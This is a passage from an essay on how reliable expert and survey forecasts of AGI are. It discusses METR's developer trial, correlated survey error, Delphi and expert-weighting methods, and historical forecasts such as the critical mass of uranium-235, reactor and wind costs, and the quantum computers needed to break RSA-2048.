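The programmers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down, and doing the work barely changed their minds. Outsiders' forecasts were even less accurate. Experts in economics predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. Knowing the work therefore helped the programmers judge better than experts in the technology did, but they still couldn't tell whether AI was helping or slowing them down.

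Kahneman and Klein's second condition may explain why experience didn't help much. Programmers see whether their code works and how long a task took with AI, but they never see how long the same task would have taken without it, so they get almost no feedback on the time saved. Using a tool every day may therefore make people more confident in their estimates without making those estimates more accurate.

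The result doesn't apply to all programmers. These 16 knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left less for an AI tool to add. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 96 software engineers at Google, which estimated that AI cut their time on a complex task by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. METR's programmers believed AI had cut their own time by almost exactly the same percentage. Perhaps they had a reasonable idea of how AI affects programmers in general but didn't notice that their own work was an exception.

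AI tools have also improved. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with newer tools and more programmers. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for programmers who had taken part in the original trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits it estimated a cut of 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's working time.

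METR thinks the true saving could be much larger, because selection had biased the experiment. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks where they thought it would help most. Suppose AI halves the time for four out of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if programmers withhold those four tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of zero. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal and announces a redesign. Some programmers reported very large time savings, but the first trial had given METR good reason not to rely on such reports.

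The 2025 trial is a reason to be cautious about polls on AGI. If experienced people can misjudge a tool they used an hour ago, their confidence about a machine that nobody has built deserves little weight by itself. But the programmers had to compare their work with something they never observed, while a researcher forecasting AGI can use published trends and arguments that don't depend on personal impressions.

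We also can't tell from METR's trial in which direction a poll of developers would be wrong. The programmers in the trial overestimated how much AI was helping them, while the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated how fast language models would improve. Moving every developer's AGI date ten years later to correct for enthusiasm could make the forecast worse.

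## Can more respondents or better methods remove the errors?

The AI Impacts survey had 352 respondents in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. Adding respondents averages out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that most of them share. Simple algebra gives the size of the error that remains.

Suppose n people estimate the year of AGI, and the true year is θ. Person i answers

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

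The error b is shared by everyone, such as when a question's wording shifts every answer ten years later. Person i's own error, eᵢ, averages zero over many questions and has variance s² (its average squared size). The average correlation between two people's own errors is r, which ranges from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

The average answer misses the truth by b plus the average of the eᵢ. Its expected squared error is therefore b² plus the variance of that average. To get the variance, add up all n² pairings of one person's error with another's and divide by n². In n of the pairings a person is paired with themselves, which contributes s². The other n(n − 1) pair two different people and contribute r × s². So

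expected squared error = b² + [n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²] ÷ n² = b² + s² × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

As n grows, the last term shrinks to nothing and b² + r × s² remains.

If the n people were independent, r would be zero and the bracket would equal 1 ÷ n. A correlated group of n people is therefore equivalent to 1 ÷ [r + (1 − r) ÷ n] independent people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this measure to the statistician Leslie Kish.

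| Assumed correlation r | Worth of 10 respondents | Worth of 2,778 respondents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,778 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 2,768 extra people add the equivalent of less than one independent opinion, and b does not change. Clemen and Winkler studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low".

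Suppose b is 10 years, s is 20 years and r is 0.3. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 22 years for one person, 16 for ten people and 15 for 2,778. The pollster can't tell from the answers how large this error is, because their spread reflects only the part of the error that people don't share, (1 − r) × s². With 2,778 respondents, the usual calculation would give a margin of error of about seven months either way.

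Nobody knows b or r for forecasts of AGI. Estimating them would take many similar questions whose answers are known. On a single question, b can't be distinguished from individual errors that happen to lean the same way. Averaging removes neither, so both count as shared error here.

### Why researchers make the same mistakes

Experts can make similar errors simply because they have read the same things, a case that *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses. Suppose each researcher averages ten equally reliable pieces of evidence, three common to everyone and seven private. The correlation between two researchers' errors is then 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. The common share could easily be larger for AI researchers, because they read the same papers, see the same benchmark results and hear the same public forecasts from company leaders.

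Some of the public forecasts come from earlier polls. AI Impacts says its survey invitations link to its past surveys, so a respondent could look up the previous round's date for HLMI before giving their own. The number who did so is unknown.

AI systems may be another source of shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many forecasters can now privately consult the same AI model, which makes their answers less independent even if they never speak to each other. Polling AI models as well as people wouldn't solve this, because several studies have found that the errors of different language models are correlated, and more strongly among more capable models.

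Averaging helps most when people err in opposite directions, which *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, calls bracketing. If one expert says 2035 and another 2055, and AGI arrives in 2045, their average is exactly right although each is ten years out. If AGI arrives in 2030, the experts are 5 and 25 years out, and the average of their forecasts is 15 years out, which is no better than their average error.

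We can't tell which case applies from how the answers are spread. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) examined the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of professional forecasters. If individual estimates scattered evenly around the truth, the average should have been further off when the answers were lopsided, but the correlation between lopsidedness and error was only 0.03. So a symmetrical spread of AGI dates wouldn't be evidence that the middle date is correct.

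A pollster can do more by finding people who are wrong for different reasons. Take two very large groups, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group but 0.1 between them. The average of the two groups' averages has a variance of

s² × (0.3 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.2 × s²

That is equivalent to polling five independent people, whereas enlarging one group could never be equivalent to polling more than 3.3. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, partly to challenge shared assumptions. These specialists know less about AI, so their own errors may be larger, and the larger those errors are, the smaller the gain from including them.

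### From three answers to one curve

Better analysis might reduce the errors without a new sample. AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. In December 2024, it published a reanalysis of the 2023 data in which Adamczewski questioned several of these steps.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. The fitting method counted this as a miss of only ten percentage points, although the odds were 777 times too high. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

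How the curves are combined matters more. Suppose five people give chances of 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 90% for some year. The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. For a later year they give 0%, 0%, 90%, 95% and 100%, so the mean is 57% and the median is 90%. The median starts below the mean and ends above it. If two of the five people stay at 0%, the mean can never pass 60%. Opinion about full automation of labour is split in much this way, with one large cluster of respondents near 0% for the years 2080 and 2100 and another near 100%.

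Adamczewski used the median and also pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving them equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The original paper gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.) He pooled the two questions because readers mostly hear about only one of them. Of the seven academic works he found that cited the survey's dates, six gave only the date for HLMI. He is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement but has very low confidence in the median, which he chose mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities.

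He also considered averaging the odds geometrically, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, this method gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But many fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a few of them would determine the result.

Pooling the answers to the two questions moves the date from 2047 to 2073, which helps only if 2047 is too early. If HLMI arrives in 2035, the original date will have been much closer. None of these changes adds information about AI, so none can be relied on to reduce errors that respondents share. The most useful change is to show how far respondents disagree. The middle half of their forecasts runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of HLMI by 2048, a spread that readers can't see from the date 2047 alone.

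### Letting experts see one another's answers

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause harm of various sizes within five years.

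Delphi's clearest benefit is that it reduces ambiguity. Someone who has misread a definition can notice the mistake when they read other people's reasons, and correct their answer. But the rounds don't always fix a badly designed question. The experts had to rate harm to AI systems on a scale that had no category for it, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a view of the risk.

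Feedback can also make people copy one another. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) cites an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in which people who saw others' estimates gave more strongly correlated estimates themselves, which could make the group less accurate. Suppose that feedback lowers s in the formula from 20 to 15 years and raises r from 0.3 to 0.7. The visible spread of answers would halve, from about 17 years to 8, but the error that remains in a very large group, leaving out b, would grow from 11.0 years to 12.5.

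Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous names, and written reasons give them a better guide than the majority's view. Saeri and colleagues designed their study to include both, but it's too early to know whether the forecasts are accurate. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if current practices continue. They gave the other six more than a 5% chance. Added up, those chances imply that at least two of the risks should lead to a catastrophe by then, so counting how many do will allow a crude check of the forecasts.

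The safest arrangement for a poll on AGI would be to publish both the first-round and final answers. The first-round answers are more independent, and the later ones show which differences came from misunderstanding.

### Giving more weight to accurate experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call it the best-known method of this kind. Experts usually give three percentiles for each quantity, for example a value they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and one with a 5% chance of being too low.

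These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, the truth should land in the ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares fᵢ. The mismatch over N questions is

2N × Σ fᵢ × ln(fᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The analyst then calculates the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To set the expert's weight, the analyst multiplies that probability by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are.

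Suppose one expert answers ten questions, and the true values fall in the four ranges 0, 5, 4 and 1 times. The mismatch is 1.5, and the probability is about 0.68. A second expert keeps underestimating, so the counts are 0, 2, 3 and 5. The mismatch is then 17.3, and the probability is about 0.0006. If both experts give equally narrow ranges, the first gets more than a thousand times as much weight as the second.

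Weighting experts by their performance on test questions can reduce random error by giving careless experts little or no weight. It can also reduce shared error if some experts avoided the mistake and the test questions identify them. It can't help if every expert made the mistake, because the weights add up to one, so a weighted average of answers that are all ten years late is also ten years late.

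The hard part for AGI is finding suitable test questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Benchmark scores are the obvious substitute, and they have some connection with AGI dates, since Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores for 2025. But people with later dates were about as accurate, so Cooke's weights might have done little to change the disagreement about AGI.

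### Asking about smaller steps

A pollster can also split AGI into steps that people can check sooner. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would be affected, if certain intermediate results occurred. It did this partly to find out where they disagreed most.

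The steps form a chain of conditional probabilities. Someone might give an 80% chance that AI will complete software projects lasting several weeks by 2030. If that happens, they give a 60% chance that AI will do more than half of AI research by 2033, and if both happen, a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. The chance of reaching AGI by this route is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

If AI completes such projects on time, the forecast rises from 24% to 30%. If it doesn't, the forecaster finds that out years before 2040. Two people who both started at 24% may also discover that one doubts the first step and the other doubts the last.

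Splitting the question into steps reduces ambiguity, provided that each step has resolution criteria. It doesn't by itself reduce the error that respondents share, and multiplying the steps can compound that error. If every step deserved ten percentage points more, the true chance would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38% instead of 24%. The product also leaves out ways of reaching AGI that skip a step, so 24% is a minimum. Splitting does let forecasters start correcting the error earlier, as the first steps resolve.

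### Asking about the respondent's own subfield

The economist Robin Hanson thought that AI researchers would judge past progress in their own subfield better than future progress in the whole field. From 2012 he informally asked about 15 of them how far their subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Most said 5 to 10% of the way, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up.

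At a steady pace, a subfield that covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need another 380 years, and one that covered 10% would need another 180. A small difference in a respondent's vague impression of progress therefore changes the answer by 200 years. The similar question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey produced a median of only 19 years.

Deep learning's progress after 2012 probably explains much of this gap. The samples also differ, and researchers tend to move into subfields that are advancing quickly, so recent arrivals would report a lot of progress in a short time. The pace of progress probably isn't steady either. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 60% of respondents thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% in the first half. If progress keeps accelerating, the calculated dates will be too late.

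Hanson's question may reduce the shared error that comes from repeating well-known AGI forecasts, because it draws on work that respondents have seen themselves. But it applies the same assumption, that progress is steady, to every answer. It is also ambiguous, because "5% of the way to human level" has no agreed unit.

### Asking for reasons

AI Impacts already collects some reasoning before a survey begins by asking testers to take a trial version and say aloud how they interpret each question and arrive at an answer. This reduces ambiguity with little effort, but a handful of testers can't reveal every misreading among thousands of respondents.

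Asking respondents for their reasons along with their forecasts would show how independent the forecasts are. If 80 of 100 people base their dates on the same chart of AI performance, a reader should treat that chart as one piece of evidence. If the chart later proves misleading, the reader can set those 80 answers aside, which would be impossible if the poll had collected only dates.

Interviews can also show where groups disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that academic researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories, although both groups accepted that AI could one day improve itself. Pollsters could therefore ask both groups what they expect to happen once AI does most AI research, instead of averaging their predicted dates for AGI.

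Writing down reasons may also improve individual answers. Averaging two guesses by the same person helps less than averaging guesses by two people, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites an experiment in which the gain grew when people reconsidered the question from a different premise. For example, a respondent who had assumed that scaling would be enough could give a second date assuming that it won't be. Averaging the two dates mainly reduces random error, but it could also reduce shared error if most respondents had started from the same mistaken premise.

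## Have experts correctly described other systems before they were built?

Some philosophers have argued that nobody can describe an invention before someone invents it. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, gave the most general version of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. A chemist who worked out today what she was going to discover next year would have discovered it today. Popper concluded that no society can know its own discoveries in advance, and that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because discoveries help to determine it.

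Alasdair MacIntyre applied the idea to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines a Stone Age forecaster predicting that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

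1. To predict a new invention, you have to say what it will be.
2. If you can say what it will be in enough detail to build it, you have invented it.
3. So nobody can predict an invention that is still to be invented.

The conclusion follows only if every prediction has to be detailed enough to build from, and most predictions aren't. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted that within ten generations one person could move a load that then took four people. That prediction gives a date and a level of performance but no mechanism, so either the wheel or a harnessed ox could have made it true.

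*Popper and the Course of History*, an opinion piece in Mises Wire, mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. Its main objection is that Popper's premise, that nobody has future knowledge now, is true by definition, because he counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it yet. The essay compares him to a professor who tells a class that they can't answer any question whose answer they don't know. The professor is right, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions.

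How far this argument applies to AGI depends on how much new knowledge AGI requires, which people disagree about. If existing methods are enough, developers already know most of the design and the argument hardly applies. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, no poll can reveal it. The argument is therefore most relevant to the 76% of respondents in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They could say that something was missing, but could describe it only if they had already thought of it.

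The logic doesn't rule out a good forecast of AGI's date, test scores or running costs. Popper also thought long-range forecasts worked only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses. AI research has none of these properties, but neither did nuclear physics in 1940, when physicists made some good predictions about the atomic bomb.

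### The parts of a self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann came close to doing what MacIntyre says is impossible. In lectures from 1948 onwards, he worked out what a machine would need in order to copy itself. A machine seems to need more parts than anything it builds, because it has to contain the plans as well as the tools, so it's hard to see how it could build something as complicated as itself.

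Von Neumann's solution has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine described on a tape;
- a copier, which duplicates any tape;
- a controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and then puts the new tape into the new machine;
- a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The constructor reads the tape and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The original copier then duplicates the tape, and the original controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then copy itself in the same way.

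The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as symbols to copy without interpreting them. If it could only follow instructions, the tape would have to describe itself, including the part that describes itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann also saw that an accidental change to the tape would pass to the machine's descendants, much like a mutation.

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, and biologists later found that cells both read DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide. Von Neumann had correctly described this general organisation of heredity, although he did not know about the double helix or the genetic code. He could do this because he was asking what any self-reproducing machine must contain, which logic can partly answer. He also knew that such machines were possible, since living things reproduce.

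Von Neumann's theory was much less informative about size. He designed a self-reproducing machine on a grid of squares that each change according to simple rules, and it would have taken up roughly 200,000 squares. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton created a self-reproducing loop that starts with 86 squares. Langton's loop is less capable because it can only build copies of itself, but it also both follows its instructions and copies them. Someone who knew von Neumann's principle could therefore have overestimated the size of the smallest example by a factor of more than 2,000.

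### How much uranium does a bomb need?

Physicists calculated a size for the most important part of the atomic bomb. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Some neutrons escape through the surface first, but a smaller share escapes from a larger sphere of uranium. At the critical mass, just enough neutrons remain to keep the reaction going.

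In 1939 a uranium bomb looked impractical. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, found that a bomb made of ordinary uranium would need tonnes of it. Niels Bohr and several colleagues concluded that April that a bomb wasn't feasible. Henry Tizard, who advised the British government on air defence, put the odds against one at 100,000 to 1. Then Otto Frisch, another refugee in Birmingham, considered using pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. In March 1940 he and Peierls calculated that 0.6 kilograms would be enough for a bomb.

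Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives the formula that physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, later used for the critical radius:

r = (π ÷ √3) × f ÷ [n × √((ν − 1) × σF × σT)]

Here n is the number of nuclei per unit of volume, and ν is the number of neutrons that each fission releases. The cross section σF is the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron for fission, and σT is the effective area for fission and most other collisions combined. The correction factor f depends on ν and the ratio of the two areas.

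The mass of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so errors in the inputs grow quickly. Doubling both cross sections by mistake halves the radius and cuts the mass to an eighth. Frisch and Peierls used 10 barns (the usual unit for cross sections) for fission, and the true value is about 1.2. Frisch later called his own figure "vastly optimistic". Chadwick thinks they were influenced by a measurement from Paris that covered all collisions, not just fission. They knew a 1939 paper by Bohr and John Wheeler, but seem to have missed an American measurement in it that implied a much lower figure.

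| Date | Source | Critical mass of uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD, the British government's committee on the bomb | 9 "most likely", 43 "pessimistic" |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 |
| March 1943 | Richard Tolman | 15 to 45 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | 60 |
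| Today | Detailed simulation | 46 |

The first estimate was 77 times too small. Three years later Oppenheimer's was only 30% too large, although some of that improvement was luck. He assumed that uranium splits more easily and releases fewer neutrons than it really does, and these errors partly cancelled out. He also seems to have made an arithmetic error, because Chadwick gets 77 kilograms by putting Oppenheimer's inputs into the formula. With modern inputs the formula gives 55 kilograms, about 20% too high. The theory was sound from early on, and the estimates improved mainly because physicists could measure its inputs.

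Even the 1940 estimate was accurate enough to show the British government that the uranium for a bomb would weigh kilograms, not tonnes, so an aeroplane could carry it. The estimate didn't cover the weight of the whole weapon, and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima weighed more than four tonnes. The critical mass also depends somewhat on the design, because surrounding the uranium with a material that reflects neutrons cuts the amount needed by a little more than half.

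The physicists were less successful at predicting the design of the plutonium bomb. Los Alamos first planned to make plutonium explode by firing one piece into another, as in the uranium bomb. Then its scientists learned that plutonium from reactors contains an isotope that often splits by itself, which would have set the bomb off too early. They had to switch to squeezing a plutonium sphere with explosives. They had used theory to estimate how much plutonium they needed before they knew a workable way to detonate it.

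Experts also found it difficult to predict dates. The MAUD committee thought in 1941 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, but the first test took place in July 1945. In Germany, Werner Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that a bomb would take many years and was probably also beyond the means of Germany's enemies. His forecast depended as much on industry and budgets as on physics, and he badly underestimated what the United States would spend.

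*Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) also describes how Heisenberg gave different figures for the critical mass at different times. In 1942 he reportedly told a field marshal that a bomb able to destroy London would be the size of a pineapple, and told another physicist that a few kilograms would start a chain reaction. When he heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, he doubted that the bomb was nuclear because he couldn't believe that the Americans had two tonnes of uranium-235. The chemist Otto Hahn reminded him that he had previously given a figure of 50 kilograms.

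Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war and defends him, thinks Heisenberg had only ever made a rough estimate and had forgotten it. Others suspect he was hiding what he knew. Eight days after the bombing, he gave his fellow prisoners a correct theory of the bomb. So one of the best physicists of the century could be wrong by a factor of 40 when he answered from memory, even though he was able to work out the correct theory.

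Peierls later said that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached answers similar to his and Frisch's if asked the right questions. A 1939 poll on whether atomic bombs were possible would probably have collected opinions like Tizard's. Asking physicists to calculate the critical mass of pure uranium-235 would have been far more useful, even though the first answer was 77 times too small.

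### The cost of reactors and wind turbines

Theory doesn't determine what a machine will cost, so energy researchers often ask experts. In 2013 Ahmed Abdulla, Inês Azevedo and Granger Morgan published a study of expert judgments about small modular reactors, nuclear reactors that a factory would make in parts and ship to the site. (Morgan had also led the study of airborne particles whose approach the AGI-09 pollsters borrowed.) The three researchers interviewed 16 experts who had worked on, or had access to, cost assessments of such reactors. Each expert received detailed technical descriptions of two designs and gave probabilities for their cost and construction time in several scenarios.

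Cost here means the overnight cost, which excludes interest, as if the plant were built in one night. The experts' median estimates ranged from $4,000 to $16,300 per kilowatt for a 45-megawatt reactor, and from $3,200 to $7,100 per kilowatt for a 225-megawatt reactor. Their estimates also differed by a factor of more than 2.5 for a large reactor of a kind already under construction.

The first budgets for actual projects were high. The American company NuScale had developed a reactor of about the smaller size and later raised its output to 77 megawatts. In January 2023 a group of utilities in the western United States estimated that six of these reactors would cost $9.3 billion, or about $20,100 per kilowatt, and they cancelled the project later that year. In 2025 Ontario approved a budget of 20.9 billion Canadian dollars for four reactors of 300 megawatts each, or roughly 12,500 US dollars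 per kilowatt.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the experts' estimates, because project budgets include items such as interest, and prices have risen since 2013. Adjusted for general inflation, the NuScale project would have cost about $15,000 per kilowatt in the study's dollars, close to the highest median. Ontario's budget comes to about $9,000, above every expert's median for the 225-megawatt design. Final costs may differ again, but so far the experts look too optimistic, even though they knew exactly what machine they were pricing.

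Experts on wind power made the opposite mistake. Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 of them in 2015 and another 140 in 2020. In the five years between the surveys, the cost of wind energy fell far more than the first group had predicted. The second group expected it to fall by another 37–49% by 2050, to about half the level that the first group had forecast for that year. If P is the first group's forecast for 2050, the cost in 2020 must have been between

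0.5 × P ÷ (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.79 × P and 0.5 × P ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.98 × P

Wind energy was already slightly cheaper by 2020 than experts, forecasting only five years earlier, had expected it to be in 2050. They made this error even though companies had been selling wind turbines for decades.

Part of the explanation may be that manufacturers make wind turbines by the thousand and learn from each batch, while nuclear companies build a few reactors at a time. According to Wright's law, which describes this kind of learning, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, three doublings reduce it to 0.8³, or about half, of its original level.

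In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues tested whether such rules beat experts. They compared actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies with experts' past forecasts and with the forecasts the rules would have given from the data of the time. The rules extrapolated costs based on either production or the passing of time. Their ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. But both the experts and the rules underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

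This suggests that people who want to forecast an AI benchmark should extrapolate past scores before they ask for opinions. Extrapolation helps less with AGI because it requires past data, and AGI has no record comparable to the many years of prices that analysts had for wind energy.

### A quantum computer that breaks encryption

The closest parallel to AGI may be a quantum computer large enough to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. Like AGI, it doesn't exist yet, several companies are working towards it, and people already worry about the consequences. Unlike AGI, it has an exact definition. RSA-2048 relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a 617-digit number, so everyone will be able to tell whether a machine has succeeded. Researchers also know what program it would run, because the mathematician Peter Shor published a suitable method in 1994.

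Researchers can therefore calculate how large the machine would have to be. Its basic units, called qubits, make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many of them to make each reliable qubit. The size depends on the error rate, the speed of the hardware and the efficiency of the method.

| Year | Calculation by | Qubits that would be enough | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Austin Fowler and colleagues | About 1 billion | About a day |
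| 2019 | Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Craig Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week |

In 2026 researchers at the start-up Iceberg Quantum proposed a design that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits, but it relies on connections between qubits that aren't neighbours, which are harder to build.

Gidney's 2025 estimate is smaller than the 2019 one because he used newer methods that need far fewer qubits but take longer. He assumed the same hardware error rate and speed as in 2019. The 2019 design would use 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. The 2025 design would use up to a million qubits for up to 168 hours, which is about the same total. A forecast of the machine's size therefore means little unless it also specifies how long the machine may run.

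These calculations show how many qubits are enough, but someone may always find a way to use fewer. A better idea can reduce the size of the computer needed for a task, but not the critical mass of a bare uranium sphere. Better ideas could also reduce the size of AGI, since it would be a computer running a program.

People have to ask experts when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani run a yearly survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, in which experts estimate the probability that, by various dates, a quantum computer will be able to break it within 24 hours. In 2024, the 32 respondents gave an average probability of between 19% and 34% for the next ten years. The average is a range because respondents chose bands such as "less than 5%" or "about 50%", and Mosca and Piani averaged the answers under a cautious and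 a generous reading of each band.

If Gidney's 2025 machine took the full week to break the encryption, it would miss the 24-hour limit in the survey's definition. But the respondents had a clear target, a known program and a calculated size, and their average estimate still left it very uncertain whether such a machine would be built within ten years. The size of a machine isn't enough to predict when engineers will solve the problems of building it, or how much funding they will get.

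### What the successful forecasts had in common

Experts seem to describe a system more accurately before it is built when they know exactly what it has to do, have a theory that has already passed tests, or can study something very similar that already exists.

| System | Exact specification | Tested theory | Close precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reproducing machine | Yes | Yes, logic | Living things | General design right, size open |
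| Critical mass | Yes | Yes | No | Mass 77 times too low, then within about 30% |
| Small reactors | Yes | Not for cost | Large reactors | Costs probably too low |
| Wind power | Partly | Not for cost | Existing turbines | Costs too high |
| Quantum computer | Yes | Yes | Small quantum computers | Sufficient size known but falling, date unknown |

Theory seems to have mattered most. The reactor experts had an exact specification and a long history of similar plants, but their estimates for the smaller design still differed by a factor of four. None of the conditions helped experts much in predicting dates.

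Five cases can't prove a rule, especially since people remember famous successes better than failures. Even a tested theory can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet had to be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune there. Le Verrier later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Newton's theory was slightly wrong so close to the Sun, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory.

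AGI falls well short of the first condition because researchers have no clear test for whether a system is AGI. By contrast, a mass of uranium is critical when it produces exactly as many neutrons as it loses, and it is equally clear whether a number has been factored.

### Are scaling trends a theory of AGI?

People who expect AGI soon can reply that scaling curves are a partial theory, since OpenAI used them to predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models.

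Popper would have called these curves trends, not laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend describes what has happened so far and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, can change or reverse when the circumstances behind it change. The scaling curves depend on a supply of new text and on how developers train their models, and either could change. Popper accepted that trends can be useful in practice, though, and Meng and colleagues' results suggest that an unexplained trend can still beat expert opinion.

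The more serious problem is that AI developers can use the curves to calculate a larger model's loss, but don't know what loss, if any, would mean AGI. Frisch and Peierls had a formula and knew they were looking for the size at which a sphere produces as many neutrons as it loses. They would have been in the AI developers' position if they could have calculated how many neutrons escape from a sphere of any size but hadn't known how many each fission releases. They couldn't then have worked out what size would explode.

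A theory like von Neumann's would help more. If it showed that any machine with human abilities must contain certain parts, developers could check which of those parts current systems lack. Some researchers have proposed lists of such parts, often including long-term memory or a model of the physical world. But they based these lists mostly on observations of people and on what current systems do badly. None is supported by an argument as strong as von Neumann's about the tape.

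### Is the brain a precedent?

The human brain is the obvious candidate for a precedent to AGI. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and has human-level intelligence by definition, so it proves that a physical system of that size can be generally intelligent. In 1940, there was no comparable proof that an atomic bomb could work.

An example in nature doesn't show how engineers will do the same thing. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but most successful aeroplanes have had fixed wings and propellers or jets. Birds also gave no indication of when people would fly. Wilbur Wright, who knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903, about 48 years earlier than he had predicted.

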